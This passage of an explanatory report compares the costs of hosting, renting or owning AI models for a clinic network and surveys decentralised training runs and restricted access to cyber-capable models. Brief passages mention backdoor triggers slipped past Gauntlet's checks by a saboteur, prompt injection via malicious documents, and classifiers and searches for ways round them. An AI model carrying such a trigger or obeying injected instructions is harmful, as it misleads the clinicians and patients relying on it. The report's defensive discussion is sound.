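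These calculations also assume that the machine can be kept busy. Patil measured the effect of underuse with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, running on one H100 chip rented at $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Cost per million tokens written | Typical wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

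The 100 clinics would send 25,000 requests in an eight-hour day, or 0.87 a second, which puts them in the most expensive row. Chips can be cheaper than the price Patil used. In mid-October 2026, customers paid about $2.74 an hour for an H100 by one index, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the cost in the top row falls to about $3, which is still far more than a host charges for many open models.

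Some optimistic estimates ignore this problem. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) recommends small models to firms that use less than 10 million tokens a month, and says a $2,000 graphics card can pay for itself within three months. The calculation assumes the card runs at full speed throughout working hours, producing up to 127 million tokens a month. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, a firm that used 10 million would have paid OpenAI about $71 a month, so the card would have taken more than two years to pay for itself. The estimate also leaves out the cost of staff.

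### Owning, renting or using a host

The network's monthly bill for 525,000 drafts depends heavily on which arrangement it chooses.

| Arrangement | Approximate monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B from a host | $680 |
| Two rented 96 GB cards running a 30-billion-weight model | $2,100 |
| Kimi K3 from a host | $8,700 |
| Owned server with eight B300 chips | $16,900 |
| The same server, rented day and night | $63,400 |

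overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* gives a typical price of $1.46 an hour for each 96 GB card in November 2026. The second card is a spare, and the clinics would need a trial at their busiest hour to confirm that one card is enough. The K3 row uses Thunder Compute's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Patil gives the same output price for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, so an open model isn't always cheaper.

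For this network, using a host is cheapest. Running the model on rented cards would cost the clinics about $1,400 a month more, plus staff time, in exchange for more control over their data and software. The rental company could still switch the machines off. A single clinic could avoid that risk by buying a $2,000 gaming card, which costs about $83 a month spread over two years, not counting the rest of the computer. The same clinic would pay a host about $7 a month for Gemma.

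An organisation that really needs a large server can buy or rent it. A B300 chip rented for about $10.85 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so eight cost $86.80 an hour. At that price, renting is cheaper for anyone who uses the server less than about 195 hours a month and can stop paying when it is idle. The clinics are open for 168 hours a month, which is below that threshold. With constant use, the rent would exceed the full five-year cost of ownership after 16 months. Lenovo's *On-Premise vs Cloud* (2026) gives a break-even of as little as four months, but it compares ownership with renting from the big cloud companies, which often charge more than smaller ones.

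### Deploying, securing and maintaining it

The clinics should install the model on a machine that can be reached only from their network, and require staff to log in. They should download the weights from the developer's official page, check that the file matches its published fingerprint, and choose a file format that cannot run hidden code when the model loads. For the first few weeks, doctors could use the new system alongside the old one, so that a failure doesn't delay anyone's referral.

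Keeping a model in the building protects patients' privacy only if its logs and backups stay there too. They may contain the same notes as the letters it drafts, and a monitoring tool can unintentionally send them to an outside company. The model may also follow instructions in a malicious document, so it shouldn't be able to send letters or change patient records without a doctor's approval.

Someone then has to maintain the system. The weights don't change, but the software that runs them needs security fixes. *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) found that 20% of organisations using open-source software had no specific process for responding to publicly known security flaws. The clinics should rerun their test set after each update, because it can alter the model's answers.

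For companies with enough traffic and engineers, this work can save money. In *Mozilla Report*, Carey (2026) writes that the payments company Stripe cut its costs for running AI by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, a free program for serving many users at once. Stripe handles 50 million requests a day on a third of the chips it needed before. It was evidently already running a lot of hardware, so much of the saving may have come from using its chips more efficiently. A company leaving a closed API therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

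### Why fewer open models reach production

In May 2026 SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a product or service that people rely on, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

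The 12-point gap makes open models look weaker than they are, because each percentage covers only the developers who use that kind of model. Among all the developers surveyed, about 40% had an open model in production and 45% had a closed one. Open models may also attract more people who just want to experiment, which would lower the production rate even if open models were no harder to deploy.

Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models differed less, at 53% and 57%. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* argues that money and expertise therefore can't be the main obstacle, since large companies have more of both. It points instead to immature tools for hosting, updating and managing open models. Another possible explanation is that procurement and legal departments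 at large companies prefer a supplier they can hold responsible.

Carey reports that developers who gave up open models most often cited integration, maintenance and operational complexity. Among those asked about the challenges of open models, 27% cited high computing costs, 26% security and compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Mozilla attributes the production gap to tooling rather than budget, although cost was the most common complaint.

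Paying for help may solve part of the problem. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that AI projects with an established vendor's support reach production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house. These figures cover AI projects in general, and organisations that hire a vendor may have larger budgets or clearer plans. A support contract makes a clinic dependent on the vendor, but a clinic that holds the weights can keep using the model while it looks for another contractor.

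### Who makes models run on ordinary computers

Many people who run a model on a personal computer rely on llama.cpp, a free program that loads a model's weights and runs the model on ordinary hardware. Some don't know they are using it, because popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA without an expensive Nvidia chip.

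In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied 7,681 changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. They sorted the changes by the files they altered and worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles. They then compared the patterns with companies' public statements. Counting changes shows where people put their effort, though one difficult change may matter more than 20 small ones.

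The companies that release models write little of the code needed to run them. Among 69 model families with at least five code changes each, the median developer contributed nothing to the code for its own models. Model developers made 6.7% of the changes, the project's core team made 34.4%, and people with no known employer made 30.2%. A clinic that wants to run a new model on its own computer may therefore have to wait for a volunteer to write the code.

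Chip software is another source of dependence. By 2026 llama.cpp supported 17 kinds of hardware, but its code for Nvidia's CUDA software had received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as its code for Apple's chips. Nvidia's engineers made a minority of the CUDA changes. They have been more active on the code for Vulkan, a shared system that works with several brands of chip, where their share of the changes rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of Nvidia's additions works only on its own chips, which gives its customers an advantage when they use Vulkan, though Vulkan still works on other brands.

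Hugging Face has gained influence over several steps in running an open model. Its engineers helped build the tools that convert models from its site to GGUF, the file format llama.cpp reads. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the rest of llama.cpp's core team. Gerganov's company had some early investment but no lasting funding for maintenance, so joining a larger firm was an easy way to keep the project going.

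Lee and colleagues call this "capture", but that word is too strong for programs that people have already installed. Hugging Face cannot switch off a copy on a clinic's computer, and the licence lets anyone copy the code and continue the project without the company. Its influence is limited to future development, such as which new models the core team supports first and which site the software suggests for downloads. If enough developers disagreed with those choices, they could start a rival version, but they would need someone to maintain it.

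Lee and colleagues want regulators to require developers of large models to supply tested software for at least one kind of chip that doesn't depend on CUDA. Buyers can ask for this without a new law, and can favour developers such as IBM and Liquid AI that already contribute to llama.cpp. They can also store the conversion tool and a working version of the program alongside the weights, and try the model on a second brand of chip.

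### What a local copy protects

In June 2026, a US order cut off access to Anthropic's latest models for about 20 days, Shrivastava reports, and customers could not restore the service. A clinic running a model on its own machine would still have been able to use it, and would not have had to send patients' notes to anyone. The clinic could also retrain its copy as it liked, and nobody else could retire it.

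An open model run by a hosting company offers less protection than one run on your own hardware. The company sees the notes, and a contract is usually what prevents it from keeping them.

A local copy also becomes outdated. It will lack information about a drug approved after its training unless the clinic supplies that information with each request, and it will fall further behind the best closed models each month. A clinic can use a closed model for difficult questions that involve no patient data and the local one for everything else. The clinic could also fine-tune its current model on a single machine, but it still depends on a developer for a new one, because training a model from scratch would take far more computing power than the whole network owns.

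## Training a model on computers with many owners

The clinics could train their own model by pooling their computers with those of universities, small companies and hobbyists. In decentralised training, computers with different owners train one model together over the internet. If this worked well enough, open communities would no longer have to wait for Meta, Moonshot or another large company to publish the next model.

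### Why training normally happens in one place

In each step of ordinary training, every chip works through its own batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all start the next step from the same weights. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Links inside a data centre carry tens or hundreds of gigabytes per second, while a typical home connection uploads about 0.0075 gigabytes (60 megabits) per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-weight model would take about 5,000 years if the chips exchanged results at this speed after every step.

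The chips also have to wait for the slowest one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta owned all those chips and could replace a broken one with an identical spare. A pool of strangers' computers would have many kinds of chip, and the owners could switch their computers off at any moment.

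Memory is another obstacle. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer has to store the weights, the proposed changes to them and some running records. Training a model with 72 billion weights therefore takes about 1.15 TB, while a good gaming card has 32 GB.

### Exchanging less, and less often

Most decentralised runs use some version of DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many steps before exchanging anything. One round works like this:

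1. Every site starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Site i trains on its own text for H steps and ends with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. It sends back the change, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. A second optimiser averages the changes from all R sites and applies the result to the shared weights.

In its simplest form, the last step is

new θ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

where α sets how far to move. Suppose one weight starts at 2.00, and two sites end with 1.90 and 1.96. The changes are 0.10 and 0.04, with an average of 0.07, so if α is 1 the new shared weight is 1.93. DiLoCo's second optimiser also has momentum, which means it keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds.

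A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. If each training step takes 10 seconds, the machines spend their time as follows.

| When the sites exchange changes | Time computing | Time exchanging | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10 seconds | 1,120 seconds | 99% |
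| After every 500 steps | 5,000 seconds | 1,120 seconds | 18% |
| After every 500 steps, with changes compressed fourfold | 5,000 seconds | 280 seconds | 5% |

Training separately for so long makes the copies diverge, which makes the final model somewhat worse. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss in quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single-site run to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 sites, so the real figure could be quite different.

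Compression can go much further than fourfold. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained by contributors to a network named Templar. The software divided each site's changes into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, rounded to two bits. It added the remainder to the next round's changes, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This compression made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

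Lidin and colleagues say the sites used ordinary internet connections, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second per node. But one site's changes come to about 2 GB even after compression, and each site had to download the changes of about 17 sites per round. Doing that in 70 seconds takes nearly 4 gigabits per second. The limit may have applied to each of a site's eight chips, allowing 4 gigabits per second in total, in which case a normal home connection would have been much too slow.

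### Splitting the model between contributors

The research company Pluralis uses a method that lets people contribute gaming graphics cards to training. Avraham and colleagues split Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, into seven stages, and each contributor's computer held only one stage. Text passed through the stages in order, and corrections went back through them in reverse.

The computers then have to send each other their intermediate results, which came to 671 megabits for each passage of text. Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 numbers could carry the information that normally takes 5,120, which cut this traffic about 100-fold. Several computers held copies of each stage, and every 20 steps they averaged 5% of their weights while training continued.

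Larger models should suit this method better. Doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing each stage does, so the connection has more time to send each piece of data. But a larger model also has to be split into more stages, which cancels some of this gain because the data for each passage of text then crosses the internet more times.

### Joining, leaving and cheating

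Contributors joined the Pluralis run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. A new computer first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. For the next 400 steps, it received averaged weights without contributing any. It then processed real text for 100 steps before its work counted. A computer that failed two of its last three exchanges removed itself from the run.

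The Covenant-72B project kept extra sites to replace any that left. In a typical round, about 24 sites submitted changes to the model, and the system used changes from about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. Participation was still lower than planned at one point, and the team had to alter the training schedule to reach its target amount of text.

A stranger may also send useless or harmful changes. Templar's checking system, Gauntlet, measures the model's prediction error on a small amount of text before and after applying a site's change. To save time, it tests only some sites each round, and it keeps a running ranking of all of them. It also compares the improvement on the text it assigned to a site with the improvement on other text. A site that copies someone else's work will usually improve the model no more on its assigned text than on other text, and it gets a negative score. Gauntlet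 also scales down unusually large changes so that no site can dominate the average.

These checks catch laziness and accidents well but are weaker against a careful saboteur. A change can improve the model's predictions on ordinary text and still train it to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase. Anyone who plans to rely on a model trained by strangers should test for this separately.

Pluralis relied more on controlling the machines. Its admission service verified each contributor's software, and only Pluralis's own computers calculated the averages. Contributors could not train the first or last stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed particular Pluralis machines.

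### Paying contributors and owning the result

Volunteers may give a few weeks of computer time to an interesting experiment, but a series of large models would need steadier support. Templar rewards sites through Bittensor, a blockchain that many owners of AI hardware already use, and sites qualify through their Gauntlet scores. The rewards also have to attract substitute sites. About 24 sites run for every 17 whose work is used, so the network needs about 44% more machine time than goes into the model.

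It is less clear where the money would come from in the long run. Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, published Covenant-72B under the permissive Apache licence, so like other developers of open models it has trouble recovering its costs, and using a blockchain doesn't solve that.

Pluralis wants contributors to own the model together and earn money from its use. Its plan depends on nobody having all the weights, because anyone who did could run the model without paying. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) extends this idea with methods meant to stop participants from collecting the weights and assembling a working model.

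The first run didn't achieve this separation. Pluralis operated the first and last stages itself and saved copies of the others, so it could have assembled the whole model. If the plan works, it will spread ownership to contributors, but users will lose the freedom to keep their own copy of the model. A clinic, for example, would depend on the network much as it now depends on a closed developer. Contributors should therefore agree before training starts whether to publish the weights and who can change that decision.

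### What the runs have produced

Computing in this table is the number of calculations in the whole training run, estimated as 6 × weights × tokens.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Computing | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, from Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites at once, with 112 H100 chips |
| Consilience, from Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved sites only |
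| Covenant-72B, from Templar (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 sites over the run, about 17 at a time; open to anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips; open to anyone with a fast enough connection |

Covenant-72B is the largest documented run of this kind, and new sites could join it without approval. But a server with eight B200s is expensive and normally found in a data centre. Pluralis-8B was open to far more people, though its model was about an eighth of the size.

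Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lidin and colleagues compare this with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained centrally on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on five of the other six tests. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is about what guessing would achieve. So decentralised training improved greatly between these runs, and the method no longer seems to ruin a model of this size. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so matching it in 2026 doesn't make a model competitive.

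Pluralis-8B's prediction errors stayed close to those of a centrally trained version. The run got 63% as much training per unit of computing power as an ordinary H100 cluster would have, which is respectable for gaming cards on home internet connections.

The final stage of training may suit scattered computers better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Contributors only have to run the model and send back its answers. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-weight model. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered computers may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the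 larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used an amount of computing within the range Epoch gave for those runs. If frontier runs kept growing about fivefold a year, the gap was closer to 5,000-fold by the end of 2026.

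Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, is much more hopeful in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). He cites Epoch's finding that decentralised runs had been growing about four times as fast as central ones (20-fold a year compared with fivefold), and concludes that the only question is when the gap will close. Epoch concluded that the gap was unlikely to close before 2030, because it doubted that the networks could find enough chips.

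The evidence from 2026 supports Epoch's doubts. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ calculations, and Covenant-72B used about 4% of that. Brukhman, whose firm invests in decentralised AI, also overstates what the runs achieved, writing that Pluralis used thousands of chips and that both runs were entirely outside corporate data centres. But Avraham and colleagues report using 330 contributors' machines and running the first and last stages on rented cloud computers.

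Decentralised training could grow if owners had a reason to join. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. That is more than 40 times Covenant-72B's total and roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the same machines would probably achieve less. Bitcoin's network is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a frontier run. Its owners invested that money because they expected to earn it back, and no decentralised AI network can yet offer a similar prospect.

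### BlockTrain's shortcut

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes to avoid most of the communication by changing what each computer learns. In ordinary training, a model's early layers need corrections from its later ones. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks and trains each one to recover the right answer from a version with random noise added. Each block handles a different amount of noise, so it can train alone. The finished model passes its answer through the blocks in turn, removing more noise each time.

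In the main experiment, a model trained this way had a prediction error of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model. This is encouraging, but the model was small, predicted text one byte at a time and was trained on a single chip. Six workers on one server did nearly as well, at 1.385. When Toth and Oprisa used three computers connected over the internet, the error fell from 5.580 but only to 1.811.

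They also simulated slow and unreliable networks. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the model did as well as with perfect connections, though training took almost five times as long. Quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived in time.

Toth and Oprisa report that a worker needs roughly 500 times less memory for its training records than the full model would, but the model they trained had only three blocks, so the saving for that model should be about threefold. They also served a model shape with 75.8 billion weights across three computers, but this tested how fast such a model could answer, not whether BlockTrain can train one. The method is worth trying at a few billion weights before anyone plans a large run around it.

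### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, wants institutions to train a shared model without handing over their data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is chief science advisor for the project, called *Project Tapestry*. Each partner would train on its own computers and send only weights to a central team, which would merge them. In return, partners would receive the improved model and the right to make versions that they fully own.

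The first trials ended on September 1, 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models, and no training data left any of them. The alliance also published what went wrong:

- Halving the number of merges, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse.
- The site in India had more computing power than the one in Australia. It finished its text first and merged only a couple of updates from its partner.
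- Further training on culturally specific text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

The merging result suggests that DiLoCo's 500 steps between weight exchanges may be too many for partners with different languages and kinds of data. Their copies of the model may diverge more than those of sites that all train on similar web text, so they may have to exchange weights more often. Unequal hardware is a political problem as well as a technical one, because a partner with better hardware can end up shaping the shared model more than the others.

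Partners also need to decide who controls the merging. The alliance promises that no single authority will control the run, but its design puts technical integration in one central place. Whoever works there could reject a partner's contribution or give it less weight, so the partners need a way to inspect and appeal those decisions. (Sharing weights also doesn't guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training text.)

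Tapestry planned to finish training a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if it had enough compute, data and money. So far it has shown that institutions in different countries can train a model together, but it has not shown that they can produce one anyone would prefer to an existing open model.

### Do the same methods help the largest companies?

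Kryś and colleagues point out that the companies that own the largest data centres can also use the methods of decentralised training, which its supporters often present as a counterweight to those companies. They use "distributed" only for training in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, and "decentralised" only for runs in which a community supplies the compute and nobody has central control.

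The large companies' main obstacle is electricity, since few places can supply several gigawatts to one site. They can avoid this limit by linking smaller sites. OpenAI and Google have already trained models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues expect such methods to help the leading companies keep growing and so reinforce their dominance.

According to Epoch, one of the largest data centres had about 300 times as much computing power as Templar's network in late 2025. If better methods let Templar double in size and let a leading company combine ten such data centres, the gap would grow to about 1,500 times.

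But the leading companies may not need these methods much, because they can connect their sites with private fibre-optic cables, which are far faster than the internet. A community with scattered computers does not have that option. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but its forecast is that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

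Kryś and colleagues are right that low-communication training won't weaken the leaders, and it could widen their lead. But it can still spread some power, because a community that can train a decent model of its own has an alternative if companies stop publishing weights.

Training a model on computers with many owners may also make AI harder to control. Kryś and colleagues worry that nobody could shut down a fully decentralised run, and that a company could split a large run among several cloud providers to avoid rules that apply above a certain size. The runs so far are easier to stop because they have relied on central points. Covenant-72B's sites exchanged their changes to the model through storage from Cloudflare, an internet company, and Pluralis decided which machines could join its run. Many supporters want to remove these central points, though, which would leave fewer places where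 somebody could stop a dangerous run.

### Other ways to get chips

A group that wants to train a model should first work out what it would cost to rent the computing. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that speed and the mid-October rental price of about $2.74 an hour, the computing for Covenant-72B would cost about $900,000, and for Pluralis-8B about $50,000. These are small sums for a foundation or a group of universities, so saving money is a weak reason to accept the complications of a decentralised run unless the contributors' chips would otherwise be idle.

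**Donations** have already supported a larger open training run than any decentralised network has managed. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project begun at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights on chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The plan was to use 11 of Nvidia's large server systems for about three months and perform about 2.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). That is almost six times as many calculations as Covenant-72B's training took, and would cost about $5 million at the H100 price.

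Marin's researchers also publish their code, data recipe, results and failures as they go, and they predicted the model's test score. Pretraining was due to finish on December 1, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a statement from Open Athena, one of the organisations behind the project. But one donor, whose fortune comes from selling AI chips, made a run of this size possible.

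**Set-asides** reserve part of a large computer for outsiders. Public supercomputers are the clearest example. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on a model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in the European Union. A private cloud company could do something similar, but outsiders could rely on its commitment only if it published how much time it had reserved, who received that time and whether the company could take it back. An independent committee should choose the projects, since the company might otherwise favour those that don't compete with it.

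**Compute marketplaces** let owners of spare chips rent them to strangers. They are useful for running a model or making small changes to one when a single machine is enough. Their advertised prices and chip counts are poor evidence that they can support a large training run, because the chips may be in many places and their owners may withdraw them. A buyer should ask for the exact number of chips needed, in one building for the whole run, and do a short trial before paying for the full run.

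**Cooperatives** would let members use one another's machines, but there is little experience to judge them by. Belshaw and Watson (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, 2026) planned to test an AI cooperative in which members ran models for each other. Before the first session, they decided instead to run one model across a roomful of computers, which they thought would be easier for a group to experience together. Neither plan involved training a model.

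Suppose 20 universities each have a server with eight H100s that they can spare for 100 days. Together, the servers could perform about 5.5 × 10²³ calculations, slightly more than it took to train Covenant-72B. Each server has 640 GB of chip memory, enough to train a model with 30 billion weights but not one with 70 billion. The universities could train the smaller model on about three trillion tokens. If Epoch's estimate of the quality loss holds, it would be about as good as a model trained centrally with a little over half as much computing.

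Renting 160 H100s in one place for the same period would cost about $1 million and avoid that loss. The universities should rent if they have the money. If they have only the servers, they should first do a week's trial with a model of one billion weights, disconnecting one site halfway through. They should also compare the planned model with the best open one they could download and adapt, because the open model will be cheaper and better for most purposes. Training their own makes more sense if they need something existing developers don't offer, such as full knowledge of the training data or good coverage of a neglected language.

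## Widening access to models that stay closed

Groups that train or download their own model usually get one weaker than the best closed models. The labs that own these closed models can give more people access, and fuller access, without releasing the weights.

| What the lab offers | Who gets it | How the lab can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Free or cheap use | Anyone who signs up in a country the lab serves | Cut the limits, raise the price or close the tier |
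| Equal terms for rival businesses | Any company that pays the listed price | Change the terms or delay new models |
| Staged release | Partners the lab picks, then everyone | Stop before the next stage |
| Restricted access to dangerous abilities | Applicants the lab approves, sometimes with a government | Close the account |
| Deeper research access | Researchers the lab invites or approves | End the agreement |
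| Private mode | Whoever the lab offers it to | Withdraw it, or leave it out of new models |

All of these spread access but not ownership. Users gain some control only if the lab publicly commits to rules about who gets access and how much notice it gives before cutting anyone off.

### Free tiers, low prices and equal terms

A lab that offers a free tier chooses the model, the usage limit and the countries served, and it can change all three overnight. Paid plans can change almost as fast. When Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but after July 7 they had to buy credits to keep using it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A lab that wants people to rely on its free tier could promise 90 days' notice of any cut and a date by which free users will get each new model.

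Labs also sell smaller models at lower prices. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* lists Sol, the strongest of three versions, at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, and Luna, the cheapest, at $1 and $6. One of the 100 clinics, drafting 5,250 letters a month, would pay about $158 a month for Sol, about $32 for Luna, or about $7 for an open model run by a hosting company. A clinic in a rich country could easily afford any of these.

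Equal terms matter most to companies that build on a lab's model and also compete with the lab, such as a start-up that sells a letter-drafting tool to hospitals. The lab can put the start-up at a disadvantage by giving its own product new models earlier or letting it run faster. To prevent this, the lab would publish one price list, release each model to outsiders on the day its own products get it, and keep its product teams away from data on how rivals use the model. Customers can check prices and release dates themselves, but only an auditor can check that the product teams don't have access to that data. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic's own apps and platform had it on July 1, while companies that buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft were promised access "as quickly as possible".

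### Meta's auction for compute

Axios reported that Zuckerberg plans for Meta to offer everyone free or affordable access. Paid versions would get extra compute, at the lowest possible price, through a "dynamic auction mechanism". The phrase doesn't specify the auction's rules, but a simple version shows the main difficulty.

Suppose two clinics each have a backlog of urgent test results, and one hour of fast compute would save either of them ten hours of a doctor's time. A doctor's hour costs $100 at the first clinic and $15 at the second, which is in a poorer country. The most each would sensibly bid is

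highest bid = hours saved × cost of a doctor's hour

This gives $1,000 for the richer clinic and $150 for the poorer one. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a common arrangement, the richer clinic gets the hour for $150, far less than it was willing to pay. The poorer clinic gets nothing and would lose every such auction, although its need is the same.

The auction wastes nothing in this case, because either clinic would save ten hours. But if the poorer clinic could save 30 hours, it would bid $450 and still lose, and doctors would save 20 fewer hours than if it had won. To win, the poorer clinic would have to save more than 6.7 times as many hours as its rival.

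With two hours for sale, both clinics would get one, and the price could fall close to the cost of running the chips. So the outcome depends on how much compute Meta auctions. A clinic whose work can wait could also bid at night, when fewer people want the machines. Auctions are a sensible way to sell compute for overnight work, but they ration it poorly when the work is urgent.

Meta could correct for differences in what users can afford by keeping part of its compute out of the auction and allocating it by queue or lottery. It could also give each user the same number of bidding credits, which nobody could buy or sell, to spend on the jobs they care about most. The free tier might also protect the poorer clinic, provided Meta guaranteed the tier's speed at the busiest hours.

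### Restricted access to hacking tools

Some abilities are too dangerous to sell to anyone who can pay. The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, with selected partners instead of the public. According to The Machine Herald (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed this as "fear-based marketing", and days later, on May 7, OpenAI began offering its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of vetted security teams.

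OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has three levels, according to Claw Times. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Verified defenders get a version that refuses less often when they review code, analyse malware or test repairs. The most permissive level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also helps with controlled attacks on systems the user is responsible for. The middle level is useful to small applicants, who may need help with repairs but have no reason to rehearse an attack.

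Anthropic instead released one underlying model in two forms on June 9. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to what Anthropic calls a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic did not say how many partners there were, but it named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

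Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't reach the most harmful abilities. After the June changes, blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. A security engineer at a hospital outside Glasswing could therefore ask a legitimate question and get a weaker model's answer.

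OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-5.6's answers as the model writes them, and can pause an answer so that a larger model can review the conversation. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations. Before launch, it used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for ways around these defences.

| Model | First users | When access widened |
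|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security teams, from May 7 | A preview for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, June 9 to 12 | Some US organisations after June 26; talks continued about the others |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners, from June 26 | General release on July 9 |

### How the US government stepped in

The labs did not choose the June dates entirely on their own. An executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. Because this period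 comes before the partners' preview, and not directly before public release as news reports often suggest, the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. The order also rules out using this part to create mandatory licensing.

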